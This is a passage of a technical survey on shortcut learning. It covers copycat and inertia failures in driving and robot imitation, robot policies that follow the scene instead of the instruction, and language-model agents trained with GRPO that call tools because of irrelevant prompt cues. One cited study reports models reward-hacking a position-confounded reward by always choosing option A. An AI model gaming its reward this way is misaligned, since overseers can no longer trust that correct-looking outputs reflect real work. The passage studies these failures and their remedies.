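Giving a driving policy the car's speed can have the same effect as giving it the car's history. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A car waiting at a red light stays still in nearly every recorded frame, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating and may never start again once it has stopped.

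One study trained policies on 2 to 100 hours of simulated driving and counted the episodes that failed because the car stood still. The share of these failures rose as the training data increased. More hours of ordinary driving mostly add more of the same situations, so they don't necessarily weaken the misleading correlation.

A partial remedy is to train the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well. This encourages it to extract visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead. In tests in a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

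In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the more general failure the copycat problem and proposed a test for it. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If a clone's actions are easier to predict this way than the expert's, the clone is probably relying too much on its past actions.

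The test covered six simulated robots whose policies saw joint positions from two consecutive moments. The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six. For the one-legged *Hopper*, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Some clones controlling the *HalfCheetah* runner never started to move.

### What the remedies remove

The simplest remedy is to hide the past from the policy some of the time during training. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a driving system, randomly dropped the car's past motion "to prevent using the history to cheat". This removes useful information along with the cue that the policy would copy. When Wen and colleagues applied dropout to whole past observations, the resulting policies earned less reward than plain behavior cloning with history on five of their six robots.

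Their own method removes only information about the previous action. One part of the network, the encoder, summarizes the observations as a list of numbers $e_t$, from which another part chooses the action. An adversary, a separate network, tries to work out the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$, and the encoder learns to make this difficult. Removing everything about $a_{t-1}$ would also remove most information about the current action $a_t$, because the two are usually equal. The adversary therefore also receives $a_t$, and the encoder maximizes the remaining uncertainty:

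$$H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t,a_t)$$

In the braking example, this means hiding whether the action has just changed. The encoder can still convey that the car should brake now.

On *Hopper*, a version with only this adversary earned more than twice the reward of plain cloning (683 against 293), even though its prediction error on test recordings was about ten times as large. The full method, which also limits how much information the encoder can pass on, earned 1,086, while the expert earned 1,780. The method did not significantly improve performance on tasks with images.

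In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) left the information in place but gave more weight in training to steps where the expert's action changes unexpectedly. They argue that cloning favors copying when the share of such steps is smaller than the error rate of the policy that would drive best. In the braking example, these figures are 0.2% and 0.5%. If each of the two change points counts three times, copying has a total error of 6 and watching the road still has 5, so cloning no longer favors copying.

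To find the change points, they trained a small network to predict the expert's actions from past actions alone and gave more weight to the steps where it failed. They tested this in the CARLA driving simulator, with and without the car's speed as an input:

| Policy | Success with speed shown | Success with speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| History, plain cloning | 33.0% | 25.7% |
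| History, dropout | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| History, adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| History, expert queries (DAgger) | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| History, reweighted | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policies could see the car's speed, reweighting only brought the policy with history back to the level of one without history. The advantage of reweighting was much clearer when the policy could not see the speed and had to infer motion from past frames. However, putting too much weight on the change points sometimes made the car leave its lane. Reweighting could also give extra weight to errors in the recorded actions, because they can look like change points.

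Newer robot policies may depend too little on their past actions. Diffusion policies start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that these policies' actions depended much less on the previous action than the expert's did, while older policies that predict a single best action depended on it too much. This doesn't prove that diffusion policies ignore their past, because random variation would also make their actions harder to predict from earlier ones.

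Past-token prediction is a remedy that trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, without removing any of its input. This encourages the policy to retain information from earlier frames. During use, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. The method reportedly tripled the performance of policies with long histories.

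*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) later reported that predicting past actions did not always help, and that part of the gain came from freezing the image encoder after training it on short histories. Torne and colleagues had treated freezing as a way to save computation.

### Keeping only the key frames

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing the encoder made policies that use history perform worse. It attributes the difficulty with history mainly to coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, so a robot soon encounters one unlike any in its training data.

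Big Picture Policies (BPP) is a method that gives the policy the current observation and a few earlier frames that show important events. A person describes which events matter, such as opening a drawer, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks for them about once a second. Histories that differ only in fumbles and pauses then give the policy much the same input. Discarding most frames also removes many clues to the policy's recent actions.

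The researchers compared the methods on a two-armed robot. Each task required memory, such as remembering which drawers it had already searched:

| Task | BPP | Past-token prediction | Full history | Current frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers for a key | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Serving two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Replacing a mug | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
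| Sorting and restacking a puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

Past-token prediction helped where past actions showed how far the task had progressed. It didn't help with the marshmallows, perhaps because the arm moves away from the pile in the same way whether or not it has picked any up. BPP sometimes acted too early after the vision-language model mistook an empty gripper for a successful scoop. Detection also takes several seconds, which can be too slow when the next decision follows immediately.

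A simulated task in which a robot had to enter a password gave more direct evidence about coverage. The researchers trained the robot's network to report how many buttons it had already pressed. The reports improved on the expert's recordings, but their accuracy on the robot's own attempts fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. Even training on the right information can therefore produce features that work only on the expert's histories.

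### When the shortcut moves to another input

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, found that a drone control policy for simulated forests copied its last command almost perfectly. The policy was trained on about 5.5 million frames from an expert that knew where all the trees were. Its median error on held-out recordings was 0.02 m/s, but it completed none of 60 missions when it flew by itself.

To see which inputs the policy used, Lee replaced them one at a time with their values from another frame. The expert's commands in the two frames typically differed by 1.13 m/s. Replacing the last velocity setpoint, the speed and direction most recently requested, changed the policy's command by 0.85 m/s and brought it close to the expert's command in the other frame. Replacing the camera image or the destination changed the policy's command by only 0.01 m/s.

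Lee then trained a policy without the last setpoint as an input, and it copied the drone's measured velocity instead. Replacing the velocity changed the policy's command by 1.17 m/s. The two inputs carry nearly the same information because a drone that has been flying smoothly is moving at about the speed its controller last requested.

Asking the expert to label situations the policy had reached produced the first successes, 21.1% of 180 missions. A second round of this training lowered the rate to 12.8%. Lee then tried several remedies with a third round of data:

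- Withholding both the setpoint and the velocity stopped the direct copying, but the median error on recordings rose to 0.31 m/s. The setpoint also still affected the policy through another network that predicted what would happen next.
- Hiding both inputs in half of the training frames left the policy dependent on the setpoint.
- Giving more weight to frames where the command changed left it dependent on both.

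None of these policies did better than the one from the first round, although Lee trained each version only once. Adding a separate safety system that remembered obstacles and overrode dangerous commands raised the first-round policy's success rate to 52.2% without changing the policy.

### When copying is part of the exact solution

In Lee's experiment, copying was an approximation that happened to fit the recordings. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a case where it is exactly right. A robot has a large base model that nobody retrains, and a small network, the residual head, learns to correct it. When a human operator takes over, the head learns from the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the base model's intended action $a_b$:

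$$\Delta^*=a_h-a_b$$

Suppose the operator moves the gripper to 12 mm. The correct label is this position minus the base model's intended position, $a_b$, so it is 2 if the base model intended 10 and 5 if it intended 7. A head that receives $a_b$ as an input can learn to subtract it, but then has to learn the 12 from the images, which is the whole task the base model was supposed to handle. Guo and colleagues prove that training such a head is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch.

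More data can't remove this copying, because it is part of the exact solution. Despite the theorem, cloning the operator could work well with enough data and a large enough head. The practical problem is that a small head has to learn a difficult task from a few takeovers.

Their remedy is to withhold $a_b$ from the head. On a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. The 10.0% is the uncorrected base model's rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from withholding $a_b$. In principle, the head could still reconstruct much of $a_b$ from the images, but a small network is unlikely to do this well.

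### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute the copying of past actions to covariate shift rather than to a causal problem. Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in training and those in use, and here it grows because the policy's own actions affect its next inputs.

The brake light illustrates their argument. If the light is all one knows, seeing it and setting it lead to different predictions. But the driver brakes for a pedestrian whether the light is on or off, so the predictions are the same if the policy can also see the pedestrian. In the example at the start of this section, one recorded step in 1,000 shows the informative case, a pedestrian in the road while the light is still off. With unlimited data that covers every combination of inputs, cloning would learn the right rule.

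A policy trained with limited data or an unsuitable network still makes small errors, and feedback can amplify them. If the policy errs on a share $\epsilon$ of the expert's steps, its total error over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can cause others for the rest of the run. Without this compounding, the total would grow in proportion to $T\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, $T^2\epsilon$ is 10 and $T\epsilon$ is 0.1.

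Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- Easy: the network can represent the expert's rule, so enough recordings are sufficient.
- Intermediate: the network can't represent the rule exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the learner gets into. A simulator can show which situations those are, and giving them more weight in training prevents the errors from compounding.
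- Hard: the network can't represent the rule, and the learner reaches situations the expert never visited. It then has to ask the expert what to do.

As evidence, they show that plain cloning came close to the expert on many standard tasks. On *Hopper*, for example, it scored 3,258 points against the expert's 3,554. These results are little evidence about copying, because the tasks don't add a misleading cue. Their more relevant report is that better training and different networks also gave reasonable results in experiments where de Haan and colleagues had found cloning did poorly.

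Replacing inputs, as Lee did, can't decide between the two explanations, because the policy would follow the cue under either one. A better test is to add recordings of the rare combinations while leaving the cue in place. The policy should recover if the problem is poor coverage, but it may keep failing however much data it gets if the expert acted on information the policy doesn't receive. Spencer and colleagues agree that the second case would be true confounding.

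The evidence is mixed. In the mug task, a policy with full history eventually matched BPP when it had enough demonstrations, which supports the coverage explanation. The inertia problem got worse with more data, but this doesn't contradict the coverage explanation because the added data had much the same mix of situations. Lee's drone probably had both problems. In the situations the policy reached, 34% of the expert's commands pointed outside the camera's view or to places without valid depth readings, compared with 3.7% on the expert's own flights. New labels improved coverage, but some of them depended on trees the policy couldn't see.

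### Auditing a finished driving planner

Whichever explanation is right, people who use a finished planner may want to know what it relies on without retraining it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, propose a method for planners that represent each detected object by a separate internal vector. It compares how much an object affects the planned path with whether the object could physically matter:

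1. Remove one object's vector and measure how far the planned path moves. Dividing by the largest such change in the scene gives an influence $\tilde I_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate a plausibility $\rho_i$, also between 0 and 1, from the object's type, its position relative to the car's path, the time until a possible collision, and the confidence of the detection.
3. Measure how much the object's influence varies between environments, $\sigma_i$, and combine the three, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of this variation:

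$$\text{score}_i=\tilde I_i(1-\rho_i)(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

4. Set the score to zero for any object whose plausibility is above a threshold, so that the method never flags a plausible cause such as the car ahead.

For example, a roadside object with an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.05 scores 0.855 if its influence doesn't vary. An audit based on influence alone would also flag the car ahead.

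On a test where the researchers knew which objects were irrelevant, CADET had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for the next-best method that needed no training. (F1 combines the share of flagged objects that are truly irrelevant with the share of irrelevant objects found, and 1 is perfect.)

They also audited SparseDrive, an existing planner, on real driving recordings from the nuScenes dataset. On average, relevant objects influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant object changed the plan as much as a relevant one. Removing the flagged objects changed the standard measures, which compare the plan with the recorded drive, by less than 0.1 m. Those measures depend mostly on the car's own motion and barely change when the planner receives no information about its surroundings, so they can't show whether removing the objects made the planner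 safer.

CADET's audit depends on a designer's idea of what can matter. For example, a temporary stop sign beside the road can't collide with the car, but a driver should still react to it. The audit also removes only objects and leaves the car's own speed and motion in the input, so it would not detect a planner that copies its past actions.

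## Robot policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements of the robot's arm and gripper. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of robots performing tasks, which is called behavioral cloning. The instruction should determine which task the robot performs, but if each scene in the recordings appears with only one task, a policy can predict the recorded movements just as well without the instruction.

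In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead performed another task from their training data, picking up a Coke can. The two tasks came from different sets of recordings.

### How pooled datasets create the artifact

The policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings that many laboratories made independently. Each laboratory typically has its own room, camera positions and short list of tasks, so the background or viewpoint identifies the laboratory and narrows down the task.

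Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the collection's sub-datasets. Most contained fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks were shared between sub-datasets. The count probably treats differently worded instructions as different tasks, so the true overlap may be larger.

To measure visual diversity, the researchers used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each recording into a list of numbers. For two images $u$ and $v$ drawn at random from the same sub-dataset, diversity is

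$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}\right]}$$

Diversity is 1 if all the images are identical, and it grows as they become less alike. Disparity uses the same formula with $u$ and $v$ from different sub-datasets. The robot data were less diverse than standard image collections by several orders of magnitude. The formula is exponential, so this gap is less dramatic than it sounds. At the researchers' setting of $t=20$, raising the squared distance between all images from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the diversity by about 22,000.

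They also calculated how strongly an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the viewpoint, correlates with a relevant factor $u$, such as the task. Suppose two laboratories contribute equally, share no tasks or viewpoints, and each vary the two factors independently. The mutual information between the factors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is then

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy (the amount of variation, in bits) of both factors in both laboratories. With one task and one viewpoint per laboratory, $C=0$ and the viewpoint determines the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints each, $C=8$ and $\bar I=1/3$. The viewpoint still identifies the laboratory, but that only narrows eight tasks down to four, so the policy needs the instruction to choose among them.

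A second theorem sets an upper limit on the correlation, which falls to zero when the laboratories share all their tasks and viewpoints. The limit is correct if each task and viewpoint is equally common in both laboratories, but not in general. Suppose one laboratory films from the left 99% of the time and handles bananas 99% of the time, while the other favors the right and watermelons to the same degree. Both laboratories use both viewpoints and both fruits, so the theorem's limit is zero, yet a view from the left still means a banana 98% of the time. A little overlap may therefore not be enough to remove the correlation.

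### Experiments with two viewpoints

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They trained policies on two groups of recordings, each with its own camera angles and object positions, then tested them with the camera angles of one group and the object positions of the other. Policies that had always failed this test began to succeed when each group covered a wider range of angles, or when the two ranges were closer together. Adding more object positions also helped the two VLAs, but it did not help a policy that receives no instruction.

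More variety can also make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving every task its own, each viewpoint identified a single task, and one VLA's success on the swapped combinations fell to zero.

In a real-robot experiment, they fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a VLA pretrained on large robot datasets. One camera recorded the robot moving one object and a second camera recorded it moving another. The researchers then gave each instruction with the other camera's view. They scored a trial 1 if the robot clearly performed the task that matched the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise:

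| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object recorded from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object improved the results even though the robot still had no recordings of the first two from the other camera. Some of the gain may come from having more recordings, and each condition had only about ten trials per instruction. The generated images required no new recordings but helped less.

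For another pair of tasks, the researchers cut the objects out of each task's images and pasted them into the other task's scenes. This lowered the shortcut score on the real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. They did not compare success rates in this experiment.

### Changing the instruction or the scene

The simplest test is to delete the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) reports this test on three VLAs trained on LIBERO. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ (the successor to $\pi_0$), and from 94.2% to 18.5% for $\pi_0$. But in the group of tasks that all share one scene, no model succeeded more than 10.2% of the time without the instruction, so the policies did use the instruction when the scene didn't identify the task.

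Training a model without instructions is a similar way to measure how much the scene reveals about the task. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that did. Neither result shows what a policy does when the scene and the instruction conflict.

To find out, Fang and colleagues kept the familiar scenes and asked for different tasks that were possible in them:

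| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column is the better evidence of a shortcut, since a policy could also fail at a new task because it lacks the skill. In one group of tasks, the researchers removed the object used in the original task. Average success on the requested tasks rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the policies had some of the necessary skill but often went for the familiar object.

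Rewording an instruction is a much weaker test than changing the object it names, because rewording doesn't affect a policy that ignores instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that models that handled rewording well still performed the original task when the instruction named a different object.

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, combine both kinds of test in a score for individual inputs. They measure how much the policy's action changes when it should stay the same ($R$), and what share of the required change it makes when it should change ($S$). The score is

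$$GF=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores the input is perfectly stable but scores zero, because $R=0$ and $S=0$. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the policies avoided shortcut failures on a robot, while ordinary task success had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the same measure.

A test that keeps the instruction and changes the viewpoint is harder to interpret, because a policy that fails may understand which task to perform but misjudge where things are. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained policies to open a cabinet with either fixed or random camera positions. With fixed cameras, a policy that received a description of each camera's position opened the cabinet 63.6% as far as the expert did. With random cameras, it opened the cabinet 39.5%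 as far. For a policy that located each part of the image relative to the robot, the figures were 69.1% and 64.4%. Much of the first policy's difficulty with random cameras therefore probably came from misjudging where things were.

Tests for this problem are more informative when they use only familiar viewpoints and record which task the robot attempts. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues did this in LIBERO with two tasks and two viewpoints (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026). When the pairings of task and viewpoint were swapped, $\pi_0$ never succeeded and attempted the task that matched the viewpoint 99% of the time. A smaller model, SmolVLA, succeeded only 10% of the time but never attempted the wrong task. Success rates alone would make the two models look almost equally dependent on the viewpoint.

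Benchmarks that combine many changes can also give very different impressions of the same model. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a score of 84.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-Plus, which varies seven things, including lighting, background and wording. On another benchmark, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the model averages 11% when object positions or the task change, according to *RageVLA* (2026). Memorized movements remain correct when lighting or wording changes, but usually not when object positions or the task change.

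### Remedies from 2026

Gerigk and colleagues use a method called task scrubbing to make it harder for a policy to identify the task from the image. Like Wen and colleagues' method against copying, it trains an adversary, which in this case tries to predict the task from the policy's visual features. Training keeps changing those features to make the adversary fail, so the instruction becomes a more reliable way to identify the task than the image.

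The method needs a task label for each recording but doesn't require anyone to name the cue. The cue remains in the visual features, since a classifier trained afterward could still predict the task from them. With $\pi_0$, the method lowered the share of swapped trials in which the robot followed the viewpoint from 99% to 0% and raised success from 0% to 48%. Success on the original combinations barely changed.

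The method was less reliable with $\pi_{0.5}$, where one of three training runs still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time and average success on the original combinations fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers also chose the strength of the scrubbing by testing on swapped combinations. Constructing that test requires knowing the cue, so in practice the method may require more knowledge than its training procedure alone. They tested it only on pairs of tasks.

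PerturBot instead targets three shortcuts that its designers identified in advance. An object near the wrist camera can distract the robot from its target, a familiar noun can trigger the usual action even when the verb has changed, and the robot may lift its gripper after closing it on nothing. To counter these, Liu and colleagues add distracting objects to the wrist images, write more detailed instructions, and include random and failed movements labeled with what the robot actually did.

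On 50 new arrangements of real objects, this raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 42% to 84%, while twice as many ordinary demonstrations raised it only to 48%. The share of trials in which the robot lifted an empty gripper fell from 82% to 24%. The added objects had to stay out of the gripper's way. Placing them anywhere in the image gave a success rate of 40%, because the recorded movement was then sometimes wrong.

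Liu and colleagues also tried removing the wrist camera. The robot then picked the distracting object in only 12% of trials, compared with 68% for ordinary training and 20% for PerturBot. But overall success fell to 26%, and in a separate test the robot selected the requested object only 48% of the time instead of 88%. The wrist camera gives the robot information it needs as well as a misleading cue.

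Once a robot has grasped an object, its wrist camera mostly shows that object, which may have gone to the same place in every recording. *AC-VLA* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore hides the wrist view only during training, and only while the gripper is holding something. This requires the designer to know which camera misleads the policy and when. Hiding the view could also hurt performance on tasks such as inserting a plug, where the robot needs a close view of what it is holding.

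The policy is trained with the wrist view masked but sees it again during use. This change can disturb a policy, but it evidently did little harm in these tests. Masking alone raised success on new combinations of familiar actions from 35.5% to 47.3% in one group of LIBERO tasks and from 46.6% to 67.0% in another. When Peng and colleagues also split the recordings into separately labeled steps, success rose to 64.2% and 73.3%, respectively.

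Foveated perception specifies what the policy should look at instead of what it should ignore. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings in which people marked the robot and the relevant objects to train a small network to predict these regions. It then penalizes the policy during fine-tuning for attending to other regions. In five real-robot tasks with added distractions, average success rose from 27% to 53%.

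Nobody has to name the distracting object in advance, and the policy still receives the whole image. But the penalty can't remove a cue in the relevant objects themselves, such as how they look from a particular camera. Sun and colleagues also didn't test whether the robot would follow a different instruction in the same scene.

Attention maps matched the marked regions much better after training, but this is weak evidence because the penalty directly trains for that match. Gerigk and colleagues tried a related penalty that shifted attention from images to language, but $\pi_0$ still followed the viewpoint in 68% of swapped trials.

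All four methods have results with $\pi_{0.5}$. The tests differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row:

| Method | What people must specify | Success in familiar conditions | Success in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scrubbing | Task labels | 66% → 45% | 0% → 28% |
| PerturBot (simulated tasks) | Expected shortcuts | 71% → 73% | 46% → 58% |
| Foveated perception (real robot) | Relevant regions | 60% → 69% | 27% → 53% |
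| Hiding the wrist view while holding an object | Misleading camera and phase | 97% → 97% | 41% → 57% |

Fang and colleagues propose a method that needs none of this information. They calculate one action with the instruction, $a_\ell$, and another without it, $a_0$, then exaggerate the difference:

$$a=a_0+\omega(a_\ell-a_0)$$

With $\omega=1.5$, for example, an instruction that would have moved the gripper 6 cm to the right moves it 9 cm. When a separate policy trained without instructions calculated $a_0$, this method raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the changed tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. The method can't help if the instruction doesn't affect the action.

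### Whether the fault lies in the dataset

One could argue that the fault lies in the dataset rather than the policies. If the scene always determines the task, the instruction adds no information, and a policy that ignores it can predict the expert's actions perfectly.

There is good evidence that better data help. In a real-robot experiment, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four alternative tasks. It completed 3 of 40 trials on the alternative tasks with no demonstrations of them, 8 with one of each, and 22 with two. Some of this gain may come from learning the movements themselves. *CAST* (2025) instead adds labels for alternative behaviors to existing data. When distracting objects made the task ambiguous from the image, a policy trained with these labels succeeded twice as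 often as an otherwise identical policy trained without them.

But a policy that follows the instruction would fit the data equally well, so something else must determine which rule the policy learns. Gerigk and colleagues found large differences between models trained on the same recordings. SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint, but when they replaced its pretrained vision-language model with an earlier version, it followed the viewpoint in 45% of swapped trials on average. The model's design and pretraining therefore influenced whether it learned the shortcut that the dataset made possible.

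Careful pretraining does not necessarily protect a policy from a poor fine-tuning dataset. Xing and colleagues note that the developers of $\pi_{0.5}$ largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and varied their own data more systematically. Yet after Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on two tasks with different viewpoints, it followed the viewpoint rather than the instruction in every trial where the viewpoints were swapped. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) describes a similar loss of flexibility after fine-tuning on small datasets, and tries to prevent it by keeping the visual part of the network close to its pretrained state.

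## Prompt tags that trigger tool calls in language model agents

*Spurious Tool Use* deliberately set up a situation similar to the one in pooled robot data, where the background accidentally revealed the task. The researchers trained a language model that could search the web or run short Python programs while answering a question. They used 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 problems from the mathematics collection DeepMath, where running code helps. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to every question in one group and left the other group unchanged.

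Three of the cues were meant to suggest searching: a source label that seemed to come from a web index, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others, including the opening line of a Python script, suggested programming.

The researchers trained the agent with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The agent makes several attempts at each question (eight in this study), and training makes the attempts with above-average reward more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

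To measure reliance on a cue, the researchers gave the agent each test question with and without it:

$$\Delta=\hat\pi(T\mid x,c)-\hat\pi(T\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the cue, $T$ is a tool the question doesn't need, and $\hat\pi$ is how often the agent calls that tool. Because the question stays the same, a consistent difference in $\hat\pi$ must come from the cue. A label that mentions a web index might make any model more likely to search, so the tests also included an untrained agent and agents trained without cues.

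The search rates below are for mathematics problems, after training with a cue on the factual questions. The agent had not trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

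Adding the web-index label raised needless searches by 19.9 points on DeepMath and 39.2 on GSM8K. Adding the answer-format instruction raised them by 21.7 points on DeepMath and 9.5 on GSM8K. In agents trained without cues, the same additions changed the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model, 30 training steps and a single run per condition, so the ranking of the cues is uncertain. The cues were also artificial and, in these runs, always appeared with one kind of question.

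### Why answer accuracy can hide the fault

An agent can search needlessly and still answer correctly, because it can ignore what it finds. With the web-index label, the agent searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. Like accuracy, the training reward doesn't account for needless searches. A correct answer earns 1 with or without them, even though they take time and money.

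The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 57.4% to 48.8% on DeepMath. Needless searches can't explain the whole 11.8-point drop on GSM8K, since the agent searched on only 9.5% of the problems. Perhaps the agent had also learned to reason less when it saw the instruction, which had accompanied only factual questions in training. Counting tool calls would not detect such a change.

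### Competence with the tool and the meaning of the cue

Programming cues on the mathematics problems had little effect. When the researchers added them to factual questions in testing, Python use changed by −0.3 to +5.2 points. The largest increase came from the opening line of a Python script, which also raised Python use by 4.1 points in an agent trained without cues.

The researchers think this happened because the agent had learned to search well but not to use Python well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

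Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a factual question whose prompt contains a cue, and searches in four of them. Three of the attempts with a search succeed, compared with one of the four without. Searching then earns more than the average reward of 0.5, so GRPO makes it more likely, and the agent may come to associate searching with the cue as well as with the question. If attempts that use Python succeed no more often than the others, GRPO doesn't reinforce Python use or an association between Python and a cue.

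But the programming cues might simply have been weaker. To separate the two explanations, the researchers swapped the cues between the groups. The table shows how much each cue changed the use of the unneeded tool:

| Group that had the cue in training | Cue suggests searching | Cue suggests programming |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (accuracy improved) | +7.7 to +39.2 points | 0.0 to +3.5 points |
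| Mathematics problems (accuracy stayed flat) | −1.2 to +2.2 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |

The researchers conclude that competence with a tool makes the shortcut possible and that the cue's meaning affects its strength. The evidence about meaning is somewhat mixed, because the answer-format instruction hardly mentions searching but had as much effect on DeepMath as the web-index label. They chose this instruction because systems that retrieve documents often use its format. It was also a full sentence at the end of the question, while the other cues were short labels at the beginning. Testing meaningless text in both positions would help separate the effects of meaning and form.

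The role of competence is also uncertain, because the agent always learned search well and Python poorly. A more direct test would train the agent on problems where Python clearly raises its accuracy, then check whether programming cues start to trigger Python calls.

More capable models aren't always more vulnerable. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used GRPO to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. When they shuffled the options in testing, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% right. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

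One possible reason is that GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, and there are none when a model already solves a problem every time. This would fit with *Spurious Tool Use*, where the cue became associated with a skill the agent was still learning. But ability alone did not protect Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

Some of the models that chose A could still do the mathematics. According to a judge model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reasoned to the correct answer but chose a wrong option on 66% of all test problems. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found this on 19%. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options only partly fixed the models. Two of the 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions.

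### How strong the correlation has to be

In *Spurious Tool Use*, the researchers also varied how reliably the answer-format instruction accompanied factual questions:

| Share of questions with the cue that were factual | Increase in searches, DeepMath | Increase in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
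| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappeared between 80% and 70%, but the researchers did only one run at each level, so the precise threshold is uncertain. They also tested only this cue.

The agent kept relying on the tag despite many exceptions, whereas the CoinRun agent went for the coin far more often when only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin. This is probably because a CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets no reward, while an agent that searches needlessly can still get its full reward and so has little reason to stop.

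### A penalty for unnecessary calls

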